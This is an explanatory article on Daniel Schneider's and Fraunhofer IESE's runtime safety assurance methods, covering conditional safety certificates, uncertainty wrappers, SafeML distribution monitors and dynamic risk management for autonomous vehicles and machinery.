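# Daniel Schneider's argument that AI-based autonomous systems must be assured at runtime

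## Safety approval before release, and the case for certificates checked in operation

Daniel Schneider, a safety engineer and Division Manager for Dependable Systems at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Kaiserslautern, Germany, argues that engineers cannot fully show an autonomous system to be safe before they release it, especially if it uses machine learning. He concludes that part of the safety assurance, the work of producing justified confidence that a system's risk is acceptably low, must take place while the system operates. His frequent co-author Jan Reich has headed the Safety Engineering department since 2024, according to Fraunhofer IESE's *Jan Reich* staff page.

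Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) give the most recent full statement of the argument in *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*. They trace the difficulty to unknowns that nobody can resolve at design time, the period before release in which engineers specify, build, analyse and test a system. Many of these unknowns can be resolved at runtime, when the released system is operating. For example, engineers can't know on the day of release how slippery a given road will be on a given afternoon, but a sensor in the car may well be able to measure it at the time. Machine learning now dominates discussion of the problem, but Schneider began with an older, more mechanical version, in which machines from different makers connect to each other in the field.

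### How approval before release works

*Safety Assurance of Open Adaptive Systems* (2014), a survey by Schneider and his IESE colleague Mario Trapp, describes a procedure that most safety-critical industries share. It starts with a hazard and risk analysis, in which engineers list the dangerous situations a system could cause and rate each one. A hazard usually causes harm only in particular surroundings and a particular mode of operation. For example, a tractor that lurches forward by itself is a hazard anywhere, but it injures someone only if they are in its path.

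Engineers derive safety requirements from the ratings. Each requirement has a functional part, which states what the system must or must not do, and an integrity level, which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and check the function. The engineers then look for everything that could violate a requirement, commonly with fault trees, which trace a failure back to its possible causes. They choose countermeasures and collect evidence, mostly test and analysis results, that the countermeasures suffice. They bring all of this together in an assurance case (also called a safety case), a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a stated use. An assessor examines the case and certifies the system if the argument is convincing.

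The resulting certificate normally covers only one configuration. Trapp and Schneider point out that in aviation, where verification and certification account for 60 to 70 per cent of development costs, recertifying a small change can cost as much as the original certification or more. Safety researchers responded with modular certification, in which each subsystem gets its own safety case and the integrator combines these into a case for the whole system. This saves work, but a human expert still has to assess the assembled system.

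### Systems whose partners are unknown

An "open" system may have no such expert and no such moment. Schneider's standard example is farm machinery. A scheme called Tractor Implement Management lets an implement, such as a round baler, control the tractor that pulls it, including its speed and steering. The tractor, the baler, the display in the cab and any additional sensor may come from four manufacturers, none of whom assembled the combination. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021) report in *WAP*, first published in 2015, that the products then on the market worked only for fixed pairs of tractor and implement that their manufacturers had analysed together beforehand.

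Extending that practice is difficult because there are too many combinations to assess. In an invented example with modest numbers, 30 tractor models, 40 implements and 5 sensors make 6,000 combinations, and each new tractor model adds 200 more. Trapp and Schneider considered two ways of staying with conventional methods. Engineers could try to predict every configuration and analyse them all at design time, but the number of states grows too quickly, and the structure of an open system is not fully predictable. Or they could add a device that catches failures at runtime whatever their origin. In their survey, Trapp and Schneider describe the effectiveness of this second approach as "still very limited" in practice. In *Safety in Open Systems*, the abstract of a 2022 talk, Schneider traces the problem to one assumption behind established methods and standards, that systems and their contexts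 are completely known.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, proposed moving some certification work past the release date before Schneider did. He had criticized standards-based certification as hugely expensive and a barrier to innovation, and in *Just-in-Time Certification*, Rushby (2007) called his paper a manifesto for new approaches. A year later, in *Runtime Certification*, Rushby (2008) observed that developers increasingly settle a system's final configuration only when they integrate, load or run it, and that adaptive systems even create functions while running. He proposed basing certification on explicit goals, evidence and arguments instead of compliance with standards, and using runtime verification (software that checks a running program against its specification) to establish part of the argument. Schneider and colleagues credit Rushby as one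 of the first to propose this, but add that his approach still concerned single systems. They extended it to several systems that meet in the field. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015), a survey, also presents their work as following from Rushby's.

Trapp and Schneider set out how much of the safety engineer's work a system could take over, starting from the last step of the conventional procedure and working backwards. The system could carry only its finished certificate into operation, carry the whole assurance case, or even repeat the hazard and risk analysis itself. The earlier the step, the more expert judgement the software has to replace, and the harder the approach is to build and to get approved by certification bodies. Schneider's first answer is at the cautious end of this range.

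### How a conditional safety certificate works

A conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, is a machine-readable certificate whose stated safety guarantees apply only while specified conditions hold. In *Conditional safety certification of open adaptive systems*, Schneider and Trapp (2013) explained how to specify these certificates, convert them into models that a running system can process, and evaluate them. Schneider's doctoral thesis, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems* (2014), developed the framework further and described its output as supporting an autonomous decision about whether the assembled system is currently safe to run.

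A ConSert has four ingredients:

- **Guarantees** are safety requirements that the system can promise to fulfil, each with an integrity level. One certificate usually holds several, ranked from best to worst.
- **Demands** are safety requirements that other systems must fulfil. The baler's manufacturer cannot verify them at design time, because the tractor in question is unknown.
- **Runtime evidence** is the result of any check during operation that comes out as true or false, for example whether the temperature lies within limits.
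- **Boolean logic** ties these together. For each guarantee there is a formula, made of ANDs and ORs, with demands and runtime evidence as its inputs and the guarantee as its output.

Runtime evidence is necessary because two machines that are each safe alone can be dangerous in combination. Matching one machine's guarantees to the other's demands may therefore not be enough, and the certificate may also require checks on the combination itself.

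When machines connect, they form a temporary hierarchy. The application at the top directs the cooperation and is responsible for all of it, while the systems at the bottom depend on no others. Evaluation starts at the bottom, where each system checks its runtime evidence, works out which guarantees it can give and passes them up. Each system above compares the guarantees it receives with its own demands, adds its own evidence and passes on its own guarantees, until the top application can determine a guarantee for the whole.

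Safety experts, independent organisations or authorised bodies issue a ConSert at design time, after what Schneider and colleagues call "a stringent manual check of the safety argument". The manufacturer must prove every claim in the certificate, including what follows from each demand. Assessment of the individual system stays largely classical, as Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts* page also says. At runtime, the software only checks which of the approved conditions are true. With the invented numbers above, the experts would check 75 certificates, one per product, instead of 6,000 combinations.

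### The tractor and the baler

In an example from Schneider and colleagues, a farmer couples a round baler to a tractor and mounts a scanner on the front to measure the swath, the row of cut crop on the ground. The baler steers the tractor along the swath, stops it when the bale reaches its set size, and ejects the bale. Schneider and colleagues assume that, by industry convention, the maker of the baling application is responsible for the entire combination.

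One hazard is that the tractor accelerates by itself during the standstill. The agricultural safety standard grades such hazards by severity, by whether anyone could control the situation, and by how often people are exposed to it. Here the harm is life-threatening and nobody could control the situation. If bystanders are exposed for 1 to 10 per cent of operating time, as they might be close to housing, preventing the hazard requires agricultural performance level d. In remote fields, with exposure between 0.1 and 1 per cent, the less demanding level c is enough.

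A conventional design would have to satisfy level d everywhere. The ConSert instead offers three guarantees. The best permits full automation and includes level d protection against self-acceleration. The middle guarantee permits full automation only in certain areas, which the machine identifies by comparing its satellite position with an annotated map. The default is always available but permits very little. It excludes automated steering and automated starts from standstill, for example. A tractor with weaker guarantees can therefore still be used, but in fewer places.

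Much of the engineering work is deciding what to demand. The European research project EMC2 analysed failures in a baling scenario of this kind. One failure listed in its 2016 *WP6* slides is the baler's rear gate opening when it must not. A faulty sensor or control unit can cause this, as can an unwarranted request from a third party's device. If the cause is outside the baler, the baler's manufacturer can either build in a mechanism that detects and tolerates the fault or write a demand that the other machine prevent it.

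In the example, the map-and-position check decides which safety requirement applies, so it has to be as trustworthy as the functions it governs. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge this but simply assume that somebody can build such a check.

### The braking car

*Safety-critical systems with Machine Learning component* (Schneider, 2022), a set of slides for a workshop talk, gives a shorter example. The certificate covers a car's emergency braking, and its inputs come from monitors of the brakes, the vehicle, the environment and the radio link to other road users. If the friction coefficient between tyre and road exceeds 0.9, the available brake force exceeds 15,000 newtons and certain other conditions are met, the certificate guarantees that the car will stop within 10 metres. The guaranteed distance is 20 metres if the coefficient is between 0.7 and 0.9, and there is no guarantee if it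 is below 0.7 or if it is raining heavily.

The thresholds are illustrative. The slide gives no speed, which a real certificate would need. At a friction coefficient of 0.9, a car can stop within 10 metres only from about 48 km/h or less, even without any reaction time. The slide also attaches a confidence to each guarantee, but as a letter rather than a number. The example does show how the driving function would use the result. When the road gets wet and the guaranteed stopping distance rises from 10 to 20 metres, the function has to slow down or keep a larger gap. In the same slides, Schneider calls this kind of check dynamic capability assessment and makes it one part of a wider framework, dynamic risk management.

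### From certificates to working monitors

The 2015 paper presented ConSerts as a first, "embryonic" form of the broader Digital Dependability Identity, a machine-readable model of everything relevant to a component's dependability: the requirements on it, the arguments that it meets them, and the supporting analyses. The component's maker creates the model at design time, issues it with the component and keeps it up to date throughout the component's life. It would serve suppliers and integrators during development as well as machines that meet in the field. Schneider and colleagues wrote that ConSerts covered only safety and were not yet mature enough.

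What was missing above all was a method for getting from ordinary safety engineering to a correct ConSert. Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, supplied one and applied it to two trucks driving in a platoon. A human drives the leading truck; the one behind follows automatically, close enough to save fuel in the slipstream. The hazard is a gap smaller than the safe distance, for which the authors took a published formula:

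*d* = *v*<sub>F</sub>ρ + ½*a*<sub>F</sub>ρ² + (*v*<sub>F</sub> + ρ*a*<sub>F</sub>)² / 2*b*<sub>F</sub> − *v*<sub>L</sub>² / 2*b*<sub>L</sub>

Here *v*<sub>F</sub> and *v*<sub>L</sub> are the speeds of the follower and leader, ρ is the follower's reaction time, *a*<sub>F</sub> is its maximum acceleration during that time, *b*<sub>F</sub> is the minimum braking it can be relied on to achieve, and *b*<sub>L</sub> is the leader's maximum braking. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The first three terms add up to the follower's stopping distance, and the last is the leader's braking distance.

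For every quantity in the formula the engineer has a choice. One option is to fix a worst case at design time and justify it; the authors' example is a leader that never brakes harder than 9.81 m/s². The other is to measure the quantity at runtime, with a monitor built to the same integrity level as the hazard requires. Reich and colleagues gave overall responsibility to the following truck, since it alone can bring the platoon into a safe state if the radio link fails. Its certificate reads, in words:

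- a small gap is safe if the leader's reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high, the communication delay stays below 300 milliseconds and the follower's own speed measurement is healthy;
- a medium gap is safe on the same conditions, except that the speed error may reach 4 km/h;
- otherwise, no platooning.

The leading truck also has a certificate, which can guarantee the 2 km/h bound on speed error while two independent speed measurements work, one from the wheels and one calculated from the engine. If the wheel measurement fails, only the 4 km/h bound remains, and the follower drops back without ending the cooperation. At 80 km/h, with the leader's braking limit just mentioned, the formula gives roughly one extra metre of safe gap for the additional 2 km/h of speed error and more than two for every additional 100 milliseconds of reaction time, so some monitors are evidently much more useful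 than others.

The platoon demonstration was done on paper and in models, not with trucks on a road. It showed that the derivation can be carried through from hazard analysis to runtime conditions. The authors claim little more than this, writing that it "suggests" the method can bridge the gap between the two.

Colleagues of Schneider then turned certificates into running software. In *Live in ConSerts*, Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos (2021) presented a tool that automatically generates monitors from ConSerts. The monitors are written in Rust, a programming language designed to prevent many memory errors. They judged the concept feasible based on a case from robot-assisted manufacturing. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, the opening of a 2022 online handbook, documents the approach on a robot arm that picks parts out of bins while a person brings and removes boxes. Schneider is not a listed author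 of either work.

In this example, the certificates' demands and guarantees are expressed as times. The robot needs time to stop, and more of it at higher speed, so its certificate includes a demand that the surroundings stay free of people for at least that long. A laser scanner that watches a zone around the robot supplies the matching guarantee. At the approach speed assumed in the handbook, 1.6 metres per second, each 80 centimetres of zone beyond the minimum adds half a second. Before operation, a tool checks whether each demand has a guarantee of the same type with a compatible range of values. During operation, the monitors keep sampling the evidence and take a majority vote over the latest samples, so that a single stray reading does not change the result. In the generated code, an unknown sensor value counts as false. Some evidence remains manual, since a health and safety engineer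 has to approve the installation.

The Fraunhofer team tested the performance of generated monitors on a small circuit board with a 64 MHz processor and 256 kilobytes of memory, comparable to chips in safety-critical products. They measured how computing time and program size depend on the number of evidence items, and arranged the logic so that the processor had to evaluate every item. The source code has about 150 fixed lines plus roughly ten per element of the certificate. A certificate with thirty elements would therefore need about 450 lines, few enough for a person to review by hand, which is important because the safety argument depends on the monitor. The handbook describes its risk assessment as illustrative and possibly incomplete, and the team could not yet validate the step in which the compiler turns Rust into machine code.

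These tests concern whether engineers can build ConSerts and run them with little overhead. The thesis reached a similar conclusion, that ConSerts are feasible with limitations. Schneider's slides mention evaluation since 2013 in automotive, agricultural, manufacturing and medical projects but don't give outcomes. None of these works compares accident or near-miss rates with and without ConSerts.

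### Only what somebody foresaw

A ConSert contains only conditions that engineers thought of at design time. This seems awkward for an argument that starts from the impossibility of foreseeing everything. In their 2024 paper, Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that ConSerts sort the unknown context into a series of foreseen variants, but they say this already brings significant gains in flexibility and performance over a completely static approach.

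The reply is convincing on performance. A static design has to assume the worst case of all situations, while a ConSert, as Reich and colleagues put it, lets the system act on the worst case of the current one. With the numbers on Schneider's slide, a statically designed car that must also cope with a friction coefficient of 0.7 would have to plan for 20 metres even on dry roads. The reply also holds for unknown partners, because the baler's manufacturer needs to foresee only the kinds of guarantee a tractor might give, not the tractor itself.

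ConSerts are weaker at handling surprises, because their conditions detect only some of them. If a sensor fails, the evidence becomes false and the system falls back to a lesser guarantee. But if the baler's map is missing a new playground next to the field, all inputs are still true, the logic works correctly, and the machine runs at full automation on a guarantee that is no longer trustworthy. A static certificate can also overlook a playground, but a worst-case design includes a safety margin that sometimes covers dangers nobody listed. ConSerts exist to use up that margin, so they arguably depend more on the completeness of the original analysis than the certificates they replace do.

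Schneider and colleagues concede that the variants require additional engineering, some of which tools may automate. The machines can also compare guarantees with demands only if their industry has agreed on a common vocabulary for both. The 2024 paper calls the lack of shared formats and protocols a significant obstacle. Without the information these would carry, a system must return to worst-case assumptions.

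The last difficulty is that a Boolean formula needs inputs that are true or false. That suits a wheel sensor that either works or does not, but it fits badly when the evidence comes from a camera and a trained neural network that recognises most pedestrians most of the time. The 2015 paper listed uncertainty in the runtime evaluation among its open problems, and nine years later Schneider and colleagues were still proposing, as future work, an evaluation that could calculate with probabilities.

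## Why machine learning cannot be fully assured before release, and how monitors estimate its errors

Engineers train a machine learning component on data instead of programming it. Such a component can fail even when it has no defect that a true-or-false check would reveal. For example, a pedestrian detector can miss a person in front of the car even when the detector and the camera are both in working order. Schneider explained in his 2022 workshop talk why engineers cannot rule this out before release, and he and his colleagues repeated the argument more briefly in 2024.

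### The argument

The premises are:

1. Engineers have no complete specification of what the component should do. Machine learning is attractive precisely where nobody can write one. For example, nobody can state in rules which arrangements of pixels show a person. Engineers have training data and perhaps a partial specification, so they lack a full standard to verify the component against.
2. They cannot inspect a trained network as they inspect code. A reviewer can read a program line by line and check its logic, but a network's numerical weights offer nothing comparable to read.
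3. Apparently insignificant changes in the input can greatly change the output, and attackers can exploit this by physically altering a traffic sign. Success on one image is therefore weak evidence about a nearly identical one.
4. No set of tests covers every situation. Schneider puts this more mildly, saying that it is hard to choose test cases and to argue that they are complete.

He concludes that engineers cannot produce hard evidence before release that the component will work as intended in every situation.

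Schneider and colleagues write that there is "no silver bullet for generating hard evidence" of this kind, but Schneider's slides still call validation a central element of assurance. Tests can show that a detector rarely fails under conditions like those tested.

Engineers rarely prove that conventional software works in every situation either, but they can make up for incomplete tests by reading the code and comparing it with its specification. With a trained network, they have to rely almost entirely on tests, and establishing a very low error rate takes a great many of them. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a detector errs on fewer than one image in a million, engineers need about three million independent, representative images without a single error. Schneider and colleagues therefore want the system designed so that other parts of it are responsible for safety.

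### What engineers should still do before release

Schneider asks for substantial work at design time. Engineers should use machine learning only where no acceptable conventional solution exists, and keep that part of the system as small as possible. They should also write the best specification they can, even if it is incomplete, and link it to the safety requirements from the hazard and risk analysis.

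The specification then guides the choice of data. For instance, if a car must detect children near schools, engineers can specify the distances and light conditions that matter and check whether the training and test images include enough of each. They can also test the trained network against the specification and base runtime checks on it. Schneider recommends setting out the whole argument explicitly, for example in an assurance case.

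### Whether better methods could close the gap

One objection is that the argument describes a temporary state of engineering, which better verification, explanation or testing could end.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. To address the sensitivity to small changes, researchers have developed ways to certify that some networks withstand certain changes to their inputs. But Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, including Schneider, consider formal verification impossible for most models in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023), because there are too many possible inputs and parameters and the environment varies. More powerful provers could weaken that reason. The missing specification is a harder obstacle, because a proof needs a precise statement to prove, such as "the output stays the same if no pixel changes by more than 1 per cent".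 "The detector finds every pedestrian" is not precise enough until somebody defines in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like.

Explanation methods include heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output. A heatmap might show that a detector responds to the pavement instead of the person on it. Schneider accepts that such methods can improve a network, but they can't establish that every classification will be correct.

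More test data lower the error rate that engineers can demonstrate, but the world that the data describe keeps changing. Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs in 2017 alone, as Michael Kläs, a colleague of Schneider's at IESE, notes in the white paper *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty in AI and Machine Learning* (2018). In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025), Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance of fortiss, a research institute in Munich, likewise warn that static assurance can quickly become obsolete. Their design for a self-parking car feeds current measurements such as fog and light levels into a probabilistic model, which computes how far to trust the car's object detector at that moment. Researchers outside Schneider's group therefore still saw this problem in 2025, but the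 paper assumes that the problem exists and doesn't test for it.

Better methods can therefore narrow the gap. For a robot arm that sorts known parts under constant light, they may leave little for a runtime monitor to do. The argument for runtime assurance is much stronger for a car on public roads.

### The uncertainty wrapper

If engineers cannot rule out errors before release, the system can still estimate how likely an error is while it runs. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced a method that adds such an estimate to each output of an existing component. Schneider presents this method in his slides but is not an author of the paper.

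The wrapper distinguishes three sources of uncertainty. Model fit covers errors a network makes even with good inputs, for example because it had too little training data. Input quality covers additional errors caused by rain, darkness or a dirty lens. Scope compliance concerns use outside the intended setting, such as driving in the United States with a network tested on German traffic signs.

A network's own confidence score is a poor estimate of its risk of error. Farhad and colleagues point out that the score comes from the same training data as the network and suffers from the same noise and biases. Kläs adds that making a prediction and estimating its risk of error require different information. Knowing that an image has low resolution does not help a network recognise the object in it, so training tends to discard that information, even though it is very useful for estimating the risk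 of a mistake.

Engineers build the wrapper from labelled, representative data. For each image, they record conditions such as rain and distance, and whether the network was right. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about those conditions, groups images on which the network is about equally likely to be wrong. The engineers calculate an upper bound on the error rate in each group. In operation, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and reports that group's bound. A separate model estimates the probability that the system is outside its intended scope.

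*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), which uses the same three sources of doubt, gives a rule for combining the two estimates:

*p*(failure) ≤ *p*(failure | in scope) × (1 − *p*<sub>out</sub>) + *p*<sub>out</sub>

Here *p*<sub>out</sub> is the probability of being out of scope. Nobody can estimate how often the component fails there, so the rule sets the failure probability out of scope to 1. If the failure probability within scope is 2 per cent and *p*<sub>out</sub> is 1 per cent, the total is about 3 per cent. If *p*<sub>out</sub> rises to 40 per cent because the car may have crossed into France, the total is about 41 per cent. In the paper, *p*<sub>out</sub> also grows with time, at a rate estimated from fleet data and from how often traffic signs change.

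Schneider's slide shows a wrapped pedestrian detector. It receives a camera image along with readings such as satellite position and rain, and returns the corners of a box around a person. The wrapper adds an uncertainty, which is the chance that this output is wrong. Here the uncertainty is below 8 per cent, and the engineers are 95 per cent confident in that bound. A second example has the output "No Stop Sign", a confidence of 0.9999, and uncertainties of 0.02 and 0.40. A car might reasonably drive on if the uncertainty is 0.02, but hardly if it is 0.40.

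Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that the uncertainty is often so high that a system would take countermeasures too frequently. One remedy is to combine several images of the same object. Groß, Kläs and colleagues tested this on series of ten images taken as a car approaches a traffic sign (*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, 2023). They added realistic rain, haze, dirt and other defects to the images. The network misclassified 7.89 per cent of single images. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced this to 5.57 per cent on average, and to 3.69 per cent by the tenth image. In 65.9 per cent of cases, the extended wrapper could put an upper bound of 0.72 per cent on the uncertainty, with 99.9 per cent confidence.

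The estimates cannot simply be multiplied, because errors on different images may share a cause. Multiplying the estimates for ten images with an uncertainty of 8 per cent each would give a combined error probability of about one in 100 billion, which is far too low if the same fog obscures all ten. Groß and colleagues found that multiplication made the estimates highly overconfident. Their wrapper instead learns from features such as how many of the images agree.

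Even so, 0.72 per cent is about one error in 140 recognitions, too many for a safety function to rely on without further protection. The confidence level also deserves caution because the calibration images are far from independent. They show only 392 approaches to a sign, each in 28 artificial variants. Groß and colleagues kept all data within the intended scope and left out the wrapper's scope model, so the study does not test it.

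Decision trees can also give very different uncertainty estimates for nearly identical inputs. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, give an example in which the uncertainty jumps from 16 to 43 per cent when the recorded distance changes from 11.450 to 11.451. They tested several smoother alternatives on simulated pedestrian detection. These softened the jumps but estimated uncertainty less well overall, so they recommended none of them for general use.

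### SafeML

SafeML concentrates on scope. It compares the data a component receives in operation with its training data to detect out-of-domain inputs, which differ from those engineers used to train and test the component. Koorosh Aslansefat, Ioannis Sorokos and colleagues introduced SafeML in 2020, and Schneider co-wrote several later papers on it.

The comparison uses the empirical distribution function. For any value *x*, this function gives the share of samples that are no greater than *x*. If 20 per cent of the training images have a brightness of 50 or less, the function for brightness equals 0.2 at 50. SafeML computes one such function from the training data and another from recent inputs, and measures the distance between them. One of several available measures is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the two curves:

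*D* = max<sub>*x*</sub> |*F*<sub>training</sub>(*x*) − *F*<sub>operation</sub>(*x*)|

If 70 per cent of the images at dusk have a brightness of 50 or less, the gap at that point is 0.5, so *D* is at least 0.5. For images, SafeML usually compares features computed inside the network instead of raw pixels. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system stops relying on the component and can, for example, call a human operator. If the distance is only slightly too large, the system can collect more data first.

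The original method left users to choose the threshold and the number of samples. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022), including Schneider, proposed a procedure for choosing both. They used a driving simulator and classifiers that recognise whether a simulated car drives safely, moderately or dangerously. A standard statistical calculation gave 91 as the number of samples needed to tell the distributions apart. They added a margin of 30 per cent and rounded up to 120, or four seconds at 30 frames per second. They first set the threshold to the distance between the training data and the inputs that the classifier got wrong, then raised it step by step while comparing correct and false alarms.

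Misclassified data were further from the training data, more than four times as far by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov measure for one classifier. The procedure found suitable thresholds for most distance measures with moderate driving, but the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse with dangerous driving. The evaluation was also lenient, since a batch counted as wrong only if the classifier got all 120 samples wrong. It therefore provides little evidence about batches in which, for example, half the outputs are wrong.

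A car at 50 km/h travels about 56 metres in the four seconds before the first full batch is ready. Choosing the threshold also remains difficult, and *Q-SafeML* (2025), which extends the method to quantum machine learning, still lists it as a challenge.

### From an alarm to an estimate

A threshold gives only a yes or a no. In 2023, Farhad and colleagues replaced it with the scope compliance uncertainty estimate, a number between 0 and 1. Engineers take batches of data on which the network performs progressively worse, measure each batch's distance from the training data, and fit a curve that converts distance into expected inaccuracy. A system could then apply a stricter limit near a school than on a motorway, or pass the number to an uncertainty wrapper.

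The researchers calibrated the curve on traffic signs with artificial fog and frost, then tested it on blurred images, a defect absent from the calibration data. With the limit at 0.5, each of the six distance measures missed at most one batch that it should have rejected, but between 38 and 74 per cent of the rejections were false alarms. The estimate was therefore too cautious, and the false alarms considerably reduced availability.

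Schneider, Naveed Akram and Sorokos described further experiments in two Fraunhofer IESE blog posts titled *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components*. In Part 1, they showed that artificially corrupted images of traffic signs and people were further from the training data than ordinary test images, whichever distance measure they used. For Part 2 (2024), they calibrated an estimate on 1,500 batches of 50 traffic-sign images, fitted a second-degree curve, and applied it to ten batches of traffic signs and ten of house numbers photographed from the street. They did the same for a person detector trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, with street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset as the unfamiliar data.

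| Component | Data | Mean estimate | Range over ten batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic-sign recognition | Traffic signs (familiar) | 0.02 | 0.00–0.11 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | House numbers (unfamiliar) | 0.94 | 0.88–1.00 |
| Person detection | COCO (familiar) | 0.06 | 0.01–0.15 |
| Person detection | Cityscapes (unfamiliar) | 0.44 | 0.43–0.47 |

In both cases, the estimate separates familiar from unfamiliar data without overlap. House numbers are an easy test, though, because they look nothing like traffic signs and a traffic-sign classifier cannot give a right answer for them. A car is more likely to encounter a faded sign or a new sign design.

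The Cityscapes result is closer to practice but harder to interpret. The value of 0.44 is supposed to express expected inaccuracy, but Fraunhofer IESE gives no error rate for the detector on Cityscapes. The detector may have missed almost half of the people or hardly any, so readers of the post can't tell whether 0.44 is a good estimate. The monitor would accept all ten Cityscapes batches at a limit of 0.5, the value used in the 2023 test, but reject all ten at 0.4.

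The low values raise doubts too. Seven of the ten traffic-sign batches have an estimate of exactly 0.000, because in the 2023 method any distance below the smallest one seen during calibration counts as zero uncertainty. A zero means only that the data look familiar, and even a good network sometimes errs on familiar data. Conversely, a detector may work well on an unfamiliar street.

A batch also reveals little about any single frame. One strange image among 50 can shift the empirical distribution function by at most 0.02 at any point, so a single frame with an oddly dressed pedestrian would barely change the result. Because SafeML measures each feature separately and averages the results, a dark, wet road could still appear similar to the training data even if those data include dark roads and wet roads but none that are both.

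Both monitors depend on the data that engineers collected before release. The wrapper needs representative, labelled examples, and SafeML assumes a comprehensive training set. If that set contains a few people in wheelchairs but the network recognises them poorly, SafeML is unlikely to raise an alarm when another person in a wheelchair appears. The wrapper would detect the problem only if its conditions happened to separate those images from the rest.

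## A layered safety architecture that judges risk during operation

How a car should respond to an uncertainty estimate depends on the situation. An 8 per cent chance that a pedestrian detector is wrong may be harmless on an empty motorway but intolerable outside a school. Dynamic risk management, a framework from Fraunhofer IESE, turns such estimates into decisions. A system that uses it assesses its risk and safety capabilities during operation and adapts its behaviour to them.

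### From intervening to managing risk

The framework grew out of work on the safety supervisor, a separate channel that monitors the main function and intervenes when its behaviour becomes too risky. In *A Conceptual Safety Supervisor Definition and Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Systems*, Feth, Schneider and Adler (2017) proposed supervisors as a way around the difficulty of verifying autonomous systems that use AI, but added that designing an adequate supervisor is itself difficult.

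A year later, in *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management*, Trapp, Weiß and Schneider (2018) described a system that, besides intervening, plans and carries out changes to its own operation. It does this using models of its own safety, which it updates with monitoring data. They illustrated the idea with a single car. In *A Context-Aware, Confidence-Disclosing and Fail-Operational Dynamic Risk Assessment Architecture*, Feth, Adler and Schneider (2018) designed the part that calculates collision risk. As the title indicates, the design takes the surroundings into account, reports its confidence in each result, and should keep working after a fault.

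Schneider and colleagues brought these strands together in 2024. They present dynamic risk management as a vision and a way of organising methods, and say it is not a finished solution for every system. It aims for safety and for better performance than fixed worst-case assumptions allow, and they call performance the main goal. Two of Schneider's collaborators, Weiss and Trapp, had already argued in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* (2019) that strict worst-case assumptions would make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost.

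### The cycle

Schneider and colleagues model the cycle on the way people handle risk when they operate dangerous machines, and they borrow its structure from research on self-managing computer systems. Suppose a driverless delivery van approaches a school in the rain:

1. The van monitors its surroundings and its own components, and receives data from other vehicles or roadside equipment.
2. Dynamic capability assessment works out what the van can currently guarantee, for example with a conditional safety certificate. The rain lengthens its guaranteed stopping distance.
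3. Dynamic risk assessment estimates how dangerous the present situation and the intended behaviour are. Children on the pavement raise the estimate.
4. The van plans how to keep the risk acceptable with the least loss of performance. It might slow down or take another street.
5. It carries out the plan, and the cycle starts again.

The third step judges how risky a fault is in the current situation, which certificates alone do not do. The same fault can be dangerous in one place and harmless in another. If its rear sensor fails, the van can continue forwards along an empty street but should not reverse out of a driveway. A design that fixes one response before release would have to stop the van in both cases. Schneider and colleagues want the system to tolerate a fault while the risk is low, and otherwise to change its behaviour to reduce the risk.

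Every dynamic risk assessment involves choosing which features of the situation to observe, projecting them into the future and rating the result. Engineers prepare all these steps at design time, so the assessment still depends on their foresight. Schneider and colleagues consider two problems unsolved: identifying the relevant risk factors and combining them into a criterion that separates safe situations from unsafe ones.

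### SINADRA

The simplest risk measures use only positions and speeds. Time to collision, for example, is the gap to the car in front divided by the speed at which the gap is closing, so a 30-metre gap closing at 10 metres per second gives three seconds. Such measures ignore the weather, the traffic rules and any sign of what other road users are about to do. Reich and Trapp (2020) proposed SINADRA (situation-aware dynamic risk assessment), a method that takes these into account. Schneider did not co-write that paper, but he and his colleagues use SINADRA as their main example of dynamic risk assessment.

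At its centre is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects and each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. Here is a small invented example. A car follows another towards a pedestrian crossing. If somebody is waiting there, the chance that they step out is 30 per cent. If they do, the front car brakes hard with a probability of 80 per cent; otherwise the probability is 2 per cent. With a pedestrian waiting, the chance of hard braking is therefore

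0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.02 ≈ 25 per cent,

compared with 2 per cent if nobody is there. Time to collision would be the same in both situations until the front car actually slowed down. With the network, the following car can drop back beforehand.

Risk depends on speed and distance as well as the likelihood of hard braking, so an open-source implementation of SINADRA works in four steps. It identifies the type of situation, predicts what the other road user intends, generates a range of likely paths, and rates the risk. Its developers demonstrated it in CARLA, a driving simulator, by estimating the risk from a braking car in front. The demonstration shows that the calculation runs as software, but it does not establish whether the probabilities are right for real traffic. That depends on the experts and data behind each table.

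### What high uncertainty changes

Either assessment in the cycle can account for uncertainty about perception. In the example of the crossing, suppose the camera detects nobody, but there is an 8 per cent chance that it has missed a waiting pedestrian. The probability of hard braking is then about 4 per cent instead of 2. If fog raises the chance of a miss to 40 per cent, the probability of hard braking rises to about 11 per cent. The car assesses the risk as higher even though it has detected nothing new.

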